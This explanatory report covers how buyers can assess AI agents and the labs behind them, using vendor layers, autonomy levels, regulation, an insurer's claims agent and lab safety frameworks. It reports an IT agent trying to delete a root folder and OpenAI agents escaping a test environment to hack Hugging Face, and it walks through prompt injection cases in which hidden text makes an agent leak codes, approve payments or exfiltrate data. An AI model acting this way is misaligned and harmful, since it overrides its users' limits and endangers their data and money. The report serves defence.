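# AI agents in technical due diligence: how buyers can assess the labs behind them

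## What a buyer of AI agents relies on

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payments. Companies use agents to research markets, answer support tickets, update sales records and fill in forms on websites. Most of these companies did not train the model inside the agent and can see little of how its maker tests, releases and monitors it. That dependence raises the question of whether agents belong in technical due diligence, the structured check of a technology's condition and risks before a purchase, investment or acquisition.

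The lab is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The vendor is the company that sells the agent, and may be the lab itself or a software firm that builds on a lab's model. The buyer deploys the agent in its own work and bears the first losses if the agent fails.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A person usually reads a chatbot's output before acting on it. If a chatbot drafts a reply that promises a customer a refund of $900 instead of $90, the employee who asked for the draft can catch the mistake before sending it. An agent with access to the company's email and payment systems can send the reply and pay the refund within a minute, and the employee learns of the error afterwards, if at all. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) also distinguish chatbots, which often cause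 harm when people act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly.

To count as an agent in that survey, a product had to work with little supervision, handle loosely worded tasks, and break a broad goal into steps. In practice, the last requirement meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The product also needed "write access", the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them. Write access is probably the first property for a buyer to look for, because an assistant that can write to a customer database may overwrite a record, while a read-only one may give an employee a wrong answer.

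Users cannot always tell which kind of system they are using. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single ChatGPT window covered everything from answering questions to acting on websites, so users might not anticipate which requests would have consequences outside the conversation.

### The layers under a deployed agent

An agent might handle complaints about late deliveries. When a complaint arrives, the vendor's software combines it with standing instructions (for instance, to offer refunds only for parcels more than five days late) and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model. The model runs in a data centre, often one owned by a cloud company. The model returns a request to look up the order. The vendor's software looks it up in the buyer's order database, within the permissions the buyer has granted, and sends the result back. The cycle repeats until the model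 produces a final answer or calls the tool that issues a refund.

Even this simple agent has five layers, and different organisations control them.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can see into it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The lab | The lab; everyone else sees its published documents and the model's behaviour |
| Instructions and tools around the model | The vendor, apart from the settings it leaves to the buyer | The vendor; the buyer sees its own settings |
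| Cloud host | A cloud company, or the lab | The host; its customers see the region, the security certificates and their own usage |
| Connected services, such as email and websites | Whoever operates each service | The operator; the buyer sees its own accounts |
| Permissions and data | The buyer | The buyer; the vendor and the lab see what the agent sends them |

Buyers can easily overlook the company that hosts the model. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows, offers its customers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without modifying it. ServiceNow's *Third-Party Model Card* lists Microsoft Azure as the provider of GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's documentation as the source. A customer who signs one contract with ServiceNow therefore depends on at least two other companies.

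Connected services bring in material that nobody in the chain wrote or checked. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner. A malicious comment on a website directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to the attacker.

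Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe all of them together. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a model writes a response to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. This can happen without any component failing, so checking each one separately could miss the problem. Buyers therefore have reason to test the assembled agent with their own data and permissions, even if the model's documentation looks good.

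### One company or several: ChatGPT agent and HubSpot Breeze

How much a buyer can find out depends heavily on how many companies provide these layers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025 and opened it to enterprise customers three weeks later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes. The agent could research a topic across websites and a user's files, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets. OpenAI trained the model, wrote the software around it and ran the virtual computer the agent used.

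The customer's administrators could switch the agent on for the whole organisation or for particular roles, choose which apps it could reach, and ask OpenAI to block websites. They could not see everything the agent did, because the feed of records OpenAI supplied for compliance staff included the conversations but not the agent's individual actions.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the product in favour of ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work in July, in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it promised a compliance feed that covers actions as well as conversations. Administrators also have some control over the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for September 2026, they had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before their staff could use it. All of these controls exist because OpenAI chose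 to offer them, and a buyer should check them again for each new product.

One advantage of dealing with a single company is that the buyer can ask it about the model, the software and the logs. Staufer and colleagues note that such a supplier can in principle coordinate safety measures from the model to the finished product. But the company answering the buyer's questions also built and sells everything they concern.

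HubSpot sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their contacts and deals. Breeze is its brand for AI features. Customers build their own agents in a tool that used to be called Breeze Studio, according to HubSpot's *Agent Builder* product page. The customer writes the agent's instructions in ordinary language and decides whether the agent may read CRM records, write to them, browse the web or connect to outside systems. The customer also decides which employees may run the agent. HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* explains each choice. HubSpot supplies the software that turns these choices into a working agent, but another company supplies the model. When Staufer and colleagues examined Breeze at the end of 2025, it supported only OpenAI's models.

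The customer does not always decide when that model changes. On January 12, 2026, HubSpot finished automatically moving existing Breeze Studio agents from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. HubSpot's *Developer updates for January 2026* (2026) described the change as an improvement in reasoning and performance. It may well have been, but a customer who had tested such an agent in November was running it on a different model by mid-January.

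Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model, so the customer relies on HubSpot's assurances about the lab. HubSpot says it vets its AI providers, forbids them to train models on customer data and enforces zero data retention "wherever possible". Under zero data retention, the lab does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. A buyer can get HubSpot to put these promises in their contract, but the buyer is not a party to HubSpot's contract with OpenAI, and "wherever possible" does not specify which features are not covered.

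Many buyers will find an arrangement closer to HubSpot's than to OpenAI's, since most agents on the market rely on three model families. Some vendors use several models at once, which complicates matters further. Salesforce's *Supported Models* page lists a "managed mix" that Salesforce selects as the default for its agents, with Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud as an alternative.

### Five levels of autonomy

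The same model can be a modest risk in one deployment and a serious one in another, partly because of how closely people supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale from L1, where the user directs each step, to L5, where the user only observes. The paper applies the scale to a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

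- L1, the user as operator: the user plans the research and opens the sources, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a document when asked.
- L2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, the user as consultant: the agent leads and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
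- L4, the user as approver: the agent chooses its own sources and data. It stops only when it cannot proceed, for example at a login screen, or when it reaches an action that needs the user's consent.
- L5, the user as observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch a log of its activity and shut it down, and has no other control.

Products often span several levels. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT agent at L2 to L4, with user approval for steps such as paying at a checkout. They rate HubSpot's agents at L1 to L3 while the customer is designing them and at L5 once an automatic trigger, such as a change in a customer record, starts them. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents running in background workflows can operate without it.

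*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, appears to contradict that rating, because it repeats Jovanović and Campbell's view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is probably about words. L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale describes how little the user takes part, so an agent of quite limited ability can reach it if the task is narrow enough.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action. Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from the range of actions its tools allow. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and pose very little risk. Restricting tools and requiring approval are therefore two different safeguards, and a buyer can often adjust both without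 the lab's help.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. This is a reasonable starting rule, but the level alone can mislead. Feng and colleagues observe that if an L4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what an L5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. They also worry that users who have to approve many requests will stop reading them. A buyer who relies on human approval should therefore find out how many requests each approver will get a day and what information the screen will show them.

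### Technical due diligence and the supplier's supplier

Technical due diligence commonly refers to two kinds of review, and the reviewer has very different access in each. In an acquisition or investment, the acquirer's engineers examine the target company's technology under a confidentiality agreement. They read code, study security records and licences, and interview the people who built the system. Their findings can lower the price, add warranties to the contract or end the deal. If the target relies on agents, the acquirer can usually ask to read the instructions, the logs and the target's contract with the lab. It cannot examine the model in the same way, because the target rents it. The acquirer then has to consider what would happen to the target's business if the lab raised its prices, suffered an outage or changed the model for the worse.

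In procurement, the buyer is one customer among many and rarely sees any code. It sends the vendor a questionnaire, runs a trial and reads audit reports such as SOC 2, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls over security and related matters. It then approves the purchase, attaches conditions or declines. The buyer can learn a good deal from such an audit about how the vendor protects data, but the audit is much weaker evidence of how an agent will behave, and it may not cover the lab behind the agent.

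Buyers can often identify the lab behind an agent because of data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another company, known as a sub-processor. Vendors therefore publish lists of their sub-processors. HubSpot's April 2026 list names OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Google as AI service providers and gives the regions where they process data. HubSpot offers 30 days' notice of changes to customers who subscribe to updates. The list is a good place to start, but it identifies companies, not models. A switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would not change OpenAI's entry, so the buyer still has to ask the vendor which model its agent uses.

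The buyer can then turn to what the lab has published, including any safety framework. This is the lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model or agent to report its tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI published one for ChatGPT agent, but its GPT-5.2 card, which ServiceNow cites, covers the model and not the agents that ServiceNow's customers build with it.

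A lab makes an incident disclosure when it tells customers, authorities or the public about harm or unauthorised action involving its systems. The term does not cover reports by outsiders. Staufer and colleagues describe one such case, in which security researchers found prompt injection flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025.

### When there is no lab to contract with

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. A vendor or buyer can then run its own copy on owned or rented machines. It does so under a licence instead of a supply contract, and the licence typically disclaims any warranty. The developer usually has no duty to support users, warn them of flaws or answer their questionnaires.

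In exchange, the buyer gets a copy that the developer cannot switch off and that stays the same until its operator decides to change it. Prompts need not reach the developer. Engineers can test the exact version that will go into service and, as Neumann and Singh note, examine internal details that are hidden in a closed model. These benefits are substantial for a buyer with a capable technical team and sensitive data.

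However, an open-weight download does not include the services that a lab runs around its own hosted model, such as filters on requests and staff who look for misuse. Somebody else has to provide these or accept their absence. Others may also have trained the copy further, which can weaken the original developer's safeguards. Neumann and Singh warn that the software and infrastructure around an open model can remain a black box. A buyer faces this problem when it licenses a finished agent from a vendor that hosts such a model. The vendor then has to answer the questions that would otherwise go to the lab: where it got the weights, what it changed, how it tested the result, and who will replace the model if someone finds a serious flaw.

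## Whether agents belong in technical due diligence, and how deep to go

Most companies already review cloud hosts and payroll providers before signing a contract. Reviewing AI agents too takes staff time, which is worthwhile only if the findings could change whether the company buys the agent or what it lets the agent do.

### The case for examining agents

An agent needs credentials to do its work. One that handles expense claims has a login to the expense system and perhaps another to the bank, and anyone who can influence its decisions can use both. The agent's instructions may not prevent this, though buyers may assume they do. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents and found that they typically set limits by writing rules into the prompt. Eight worried that the agent would break them. A cybersecurity team had flagged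 one developer's IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which contains every other file on the machine.

Some mistakes are also permanent. An agent that schedules a meeting for the wrong day can reschedule it, but one that emails a customer or agrees to a sale creates an obligation the company may not be able to withdraw. This contrast comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Errors can also compound. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock later in the supply chain.

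A buyer may end up running a different product from the one it approved, as HubSpot's customers did in January. Ordinary software changes too, but its release notes can usually list the functions that changed. A new model may respond differently to any of the buyer's instructions, so the buyer has to retest to find out which ones.

Agents also concentrate risk, because most rely on the same three model families. A company might buy a support agent, a coding agent and a sales agent from three vendors and lose all three in a single outage. Its procurement staff would see three unrelated suppliers unless they checked which model each agent runs on.

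Finally, vendors may not know how safe their agents are. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked reliable ways to assess whether their safeguards worked. They prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or clients' needs, and hesitated over safeguards that would delay a release. All of them worked at one large company with its own AI ethics board, so other vendors may do better or worse. But their attention to clients' needs suggests that asking a vendor about a risk can have some effect, because it makes the risk a business problem for the vendor.

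### The case against

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone. Its main example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email never sees the page, so it could refuse to help only by refusing to write emails at all. Defences therefore belong where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked sites. By the same reasoning, a company that fears an agent will issue wrongful refunds should cap refunds, which it can do without knowing anything about the lab. Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagines an app in which the system around the model permits only two outputs, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", however clever the model is.

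This is largely right, and a good reason to examine permissions first. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, the failures that buyers of agents have most reason to fear. The hot dog app is also unusual, because companies buy agents to do many different things. Lee and colleagues found that developers often reduced risk by restricting the autonomy and complexity that made their agents useful. At some point a company stops restricting, and the remaining risk depends partly on how well the model follows instructions and resists hidden ones. A refund cap, for example, does not separate customers who deserve a refund from those who do not. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in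 the system or its deployment. A buyer who accepts this will study the deployment first, and then the model for risks that the deployment's controls do not cover.

Another objection is that small buyers have no leverage. Even banks struggle to get information from their core providers, the companies that run their account and transaction systems. When US regulators proposed closer supervision of these companies in September, they said the providers sometimes gave banks little transparency and could disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A company with twenty employees is unlikely to get more information from OpenAI.

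A small buyer may not get answers, but it still decides what the agent can reach. If a vendor will not say which model its agent runs on, the buyer can deny the agent access to its bank account. Small buyers may also be able to share the work. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a proposal by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, to create an independent body that would help certify banks' suppliers. The proposal was still only a plan in August, and it does not extend to suppliers of other businesses.

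A more practical objection is that ordinary supplier reviews are already enough. Harker (2026) takes a similar view of bank supervision in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. A competent review covers the supplier's finances, security, subcontractors and plans for outages. These matter just as much for an agent, and a separate AI process would probably duplicate them. However, a conventional review rarely tests how a product behaves when someone tries to deceive it, and buyers may not repeat the review when the model changes. They can add both checks to their existing process.

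The last objection is that a lab could be excellent at detecting bioweapons risks and still sell a model that misreads invoices. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety work, which asks, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make bombs, from "downstream" work, which assesses a system where people use it. Engineers do downstream work when they consider the roads and weather that a self-driving car will encounter. Labs' safety frameworks mostly address upstream dangers.

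This objection holds for many agents, and the buyer can skip the lab's safety framework. It is weaker when the agent holds valuable credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a lab's ability to control its own agents is relevant to anyone who gives those agents passwords. The lab also decides when to change or withdraw the model and whether to tell customers about a flaw.

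Agents belong in technical due diligence as an extension of the supplier review, but only some justify a close look at the lab behind them.

### What regulators expect of buyers

Financial regulators have published the fullest guidance on what a buyer should check. In the United States, the current text for banks is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023 by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under this guidance, a bank is as responsible for work it hands to a supplier as for work done by its own staff. The agencies want the depth of a review to match the risk, with the most thorough reviews for critical activities, such as those with a significant effect on customers. They also advise banks to consider whether they depend on one provider for several activities, and whether an audit report covers the service they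 are buying.

The guidance is particularly useful when a supplier will not answer questions. The bank should record what it could not find out and understand the resulting risk. It can then look for other evidence, add controls or monitoring, or choose another supplier. A company of any size or industry can follow the same steps with a lab.

The agencies proposed a looser replacement on September 11, 2026, which Morrison Foerster summarizes in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal would drop the category of critical activities and have banks concentrate on "higher-risk" relationships, where a disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. Examiners would give weight to a bank's reasonable judgement, and banks could leave low-risk suppliers, such as those doing clerical work, out of their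 inventories. That last change could cause trouble with agents, because one that does clerical work may have access to every employee's email. Banks that shorten their inventories should sort agents by their permissions rather than by the kind of work they do.

The agencies have extended the comment period to December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), so the 2023 guidance still stands. Neither the 2023 guidance nor the proposed guidance is binding, but banks remain liable for what their suppliers do on their behalf.

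US regulators have offered less help with the model itself. In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), updated its guidance on the risks of models that banks use for purposes such as credit scoring. It excluded generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still manage the risks. It is less clear how far down the supply chain that duty extends. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) records that banks want to know how far they are responsible for supervising their suppliers' suppliers. When a bank buys an agent from a software company, the lab is usually a supplier to that company.

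In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied since January 17, 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial companies. Before contracting for a technology service, a company must carry out due diligence on the supplier and assess whether the contract would make it too dependent on one provider. It must also keep a register of these contracts. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the company rights of access, inspection and audit, and the company must have an exit strategy. If the supplier may subcontract such a service, the company must also weigh the risks of subcontracting. A hosted agent would ordinarily fall under these rules, because DORA covers digital and data services that a supplier provides continuously through its systems.

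Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published the most specific advice on agents, for companies in every industry. Following it is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. IMDA treats an outside supplier as a separate risk factor because the buyer can see and control less. It advises buyers to ask for a separate identity for each agent, access keys limited to particular tasks, and logs of every tool the agent uses. If the supplier cannot provide these, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less to do, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

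### What companies do in practice

The available survey evidence suggests that companies mostly manage the risk by giving agents little to do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) summarises a 2026 report on 500 enterprises by the IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Almost 60% of the enterprises said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% said their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The figures are self-reported, and Infosys sells services in this market. The survey results also concern limits on agents and do not measure how many buyers examine the lab.

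One example of this caution is MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, which sorts agents into five levels, according to IMDA's case study. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick check, and the company's technical architects review those at the highest. By default, MSD also confines a vendor's agent to that vendor's own platform, a rule it can enforce without a lab's cooperation. The vendor has presumably tested its agent there, but may not have tested how it behaves when acting on several companies' systems at once.

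Such restrictions may come under pressure as companies expand their use of AI. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) cites a Gartner survey of 1,303 people in which only 22% said their organisation had spread AI across several business units or put AI first. Yet 85% of heads of business functions planned to spend more on AI this year. Sweeney also repeats Gartner's warning about "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation tools as agents. This gives buyers another reason to look at permissions first, since a product that turns out to be a chatbot may need very little review.

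### When the buyer is acquiring the whole company

An acquirer takes on every agent the target has deployed, including any the target's managers have forgotten, so the review should begin with an inventory. The target can supply a list, but the acquirer's engineers should compare it with records the target did not prepare for the sale, such as bills from labs, active access keys and the accounts that software uses to log in. An access key that matches no agent on the list may belong to an abandoned experiment that can still read customer data.

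For each agent, the engineers then record which actions it can take without approval and whether someone can reverse them. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a checklist for investors, treats the lack of a way to undo an agent's actions as a sign of "catastrophic failure risk". It also suggests comparing server logs or the number of model calls with the level of automation the company claims. Some start-ups have advertised AI while employees did the work by hand.

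Dependence on one lab affects the price of the company as well as its safety. UT Ventures would ask what happens if the lab triples its prices, retires the model or cuts off access. Suppose the target earns $10 million a year, pays a lab $1.5 million and has $2 million of other direct costs. Its gross margin is 65%. If the lab's prices triple, the margin falls to 35%, below the 50% at which UT Ventures sees a warning sign. If the target says it can switch to another lab, the acquirer can test this by running a few hundred past tasks through a second model and counting how many results the target's own staff would accept.

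A change of owner can also affect the target's contract with the lab. If the acquirer buys the target's shares, the target remains the lab's customer, and the contract normally continues unless it contains a change-of-control clause. If the acquirer buys only the assets, the target has to transfer the contract to the acquirer, which often requires the lab's consent. Even if the contract stays in force, negotiated discounts, usage limits or zero data retention may not extend to the acquirer's other businesses.

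A target that relies on Claude could lose access because of who buys it. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The buyer should ask the lab for written confirmation that access will continue before closing, or make that confirmation a condition of the deal.

### A rule for depth

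IMDA lists about ten factors that affect an agent's risk, which is too many for a quick decision about how much to investigate. Buyers can make that decision for most agents using three of them.

- **Permissions:** can the agent change records, send messages, spend money or read confidential data?
- **Reversibility:** could it do something that the buyer cannot fully undo?
- **Untrusted content:** does it read anything that outsiders can write, such as emails, uploaded documents or web pages?

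The combination of answers matters more than any single one. Untrusted content gives an attacker a way to reach the agent, and the agent's permissions determine what the attacker can do through it. If the buyer can reverse the result, the damage may be small.

| Depth | Which agents | What the buyer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The agent has none of the listed permissions | The names of the vendor, lab and model; the terms on data; a short trial |
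| Standard | It has at least one of the permissions, but the buyer can undo its actions or outsiders cannot write what it reads | The ordinary supplier review; tests on the buyer's own cases; logs of the agent's actions; notice of model changes |
| Deep | It has at least one of the permissions, can do something irreversible and reads what outsiders write | All of the above; simulated attacks; the lab's safety framework, system card and incident record; an exit plan |

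One exception is an agent whose worst mistake could threaten the company's survival. It needs a deep review even if it reads only trusted material, because models also make serious errors when no one is attacking them.

Buyers should judge whether an agent's action is reversible by its consequences, not by whether the software can undo it. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical it was for a person to check them. Its agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer. This tier includes password resets. An engineer must approve the agent's fixes in the next 30%, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Sorting by type of action is sensible, since one agent can do both trivial and dangerous things. But Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible,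 which is debatable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't take back the files the impostor has already copied. For the same reason, an agent that could leak confidential data should count as capable of irreversible harm.

The three questions don't cover autonomy because the buyer can often change it with a setting. If a person approves every payment, the agent can't make an irreversible payment by itself, and a standard review may be enough. This is only true while the approver has time to read the requests.

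When a deep review leaves important questions unanswered, the buyer can reduce the agent's permissions until a lighter review is enough. This often takes less work than continuing to press the vendor.

### An insurer's claims agent and a research assistant

A hypothetical insurer wants an agent to settle small home and car claims. The agent would read the claimant's emails, photos and repair invoices, check the policy and pay up to $2,000 per claim without human approval. It would handle 300 claims a day and pay an average of $800 each, or $240,000 a day in total. Employees would decide all larger claims and all refusals.

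An insurer buying an agent to pay claims should carry out a deep review, for three reasons. The agent can spend money, the insurer may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and the agent relies on documents from people who benefit if it pays too much. For example, a claimant could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to approve the full amount. If the insurer operates in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires much of this work anyway.

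The $2,000 limit applies to each payment and not to the total, so it doesn't protect the insurer against many small overpayments. Suppose the vendor switches to a new model that fails to subtract the deductible (the part of a loss the customer bears) on one claim in five and overpays by $250 each time. The insurer loses $15,000 a day. If it audits payments once a month, the loss could reach $315,000 over 21 working days. A weekly check of 50 random claims would probably include about ten of these errors and hold the loss to around $75,000.

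Criminals who found wording that reliably triggered payment could submit 40 false claims a day for close to $2,000 each and take almost $400,000 in a working week. A daily ceiling of $280,000 on all the agent's payments would limit the extra loss to about $40,000 on an average day, and reaching the ceiling would alert the staff. The ceiling would not catch the deductible error, which adds only $15,000 a day, so the insurer needs both controls.

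The insurer could instead have employees approve every payment. At four minutes a claim, that would take 20 hours a day, or roughly three full-time employees, and might remove most of the reason for buying the agent. A better compromise is to separate payments by recipient. If the agent overpays a repair shop that works with the insurer every week, the insurer can deduct the money from the next invoice. The agent could keep its $2,000 limit for these shops, while an employee approves any payment to a bank account the claimant has just supplied.

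Some findings should change the insurer's plans. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction in a test invoice, the insurer should not let it make unattended payments based on documents that claimants upload. If the vendor will not give notice of model changes, the insurer cannot retest in time and should set a much lower limit or require approval. However, a reassuring section on biological weapons in the lab's safety framework is no reason to raise the limit.

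The same insurer might give its analysts a research assistant that searches public websites and summarises court rulings and weather reports. The assistant cannot open internal files, send messages or change records. It reads a lot of untrusted content, and a malicious page could make it produce a false summary, but an analyst can check the original source before relying on the summary. A light review is enough. The insurer should find out which companies receive the analysts' questions, try the assistant on a few rulings that its lawyers know well, and tell staff not to paste in customers' details.

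That changes if someone later connects the assistant to the insurer's claims archive. Instructions on a malicious web page could then lead it to put a customer's medical details into a web address and open that address, which would send the details to the attacker. The assistant would need a deep review even though it still couldn't change any records.

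## Checking a lab's safety framework and who can stop a release

A deep review, like the insurer's review of its claims agent, covers the safety framework of the lab that trained the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are about 20 pages each. Most of those pages concern catastrophic risks, so a buyer reads them mainly to learn who can hold back a model and what evidence would lead them to do it.

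### From a threshold to a decision

All three labs follow roughly the same steps. They describe an ability that would make a model dangerous, test new models for it, decide which safeguards such a model needs, and give someone the authority to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved.

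Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, which can order a deeper investigation before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model that crosses the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In the Critical case, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards are needed. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

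OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time this year. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had critical cyber abilities, and it slowed the work (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

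Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a warning stage. A model may improve between full assessments, so the company sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level. When a model reaches that threshold, staff work out how close it is to the dangerous level and how to respond. A model that reaches the dangerous level needs a safety case, a structured written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

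Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on written argument throughout. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. For four dangerous abilities, a table in the policy lists Anthropic's own plans beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, though readers can easily mistake them for promises.

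### Five checks for an afternoon

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and history | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Version 2, April 15, 2025; OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four, one of them partly numerical | Two levels in each of three categories | Critical levels, plus lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
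| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal "governance function" |
| Internal use | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Some safeguards apply before any release | High-risk internal use counts for some risks, but not for misuse |
| Outside review | Compulsory in limited cases, plus a yearly check of procedures | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | "Where required or appropriate" |

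**Date and change history.** The buyer should start from the lab's own website, because a vendor's copy may be out of date. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on a page it updated on December 2. The page links to a redline, which marks every change from the previous version. Buyers can often learn more from the redline than from the policy itself. In July, for instance, Anthropic stopped promising to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. It explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

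Frequent changes to a safety framework are not in themselves a bad sign. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic has published five in 2026 alone. OpenAI's framework is older than the models it now covers, so a buyer should also read *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 description of its safeguards, and check whether the promised revision has appeared.

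**Measurable thresholds.** The buyer should ask whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to meeting this test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

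Even this threshold depends on judgement. Anthropic has revised it twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under an earlier version, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the equivalent threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, and has no numerical cutoff.

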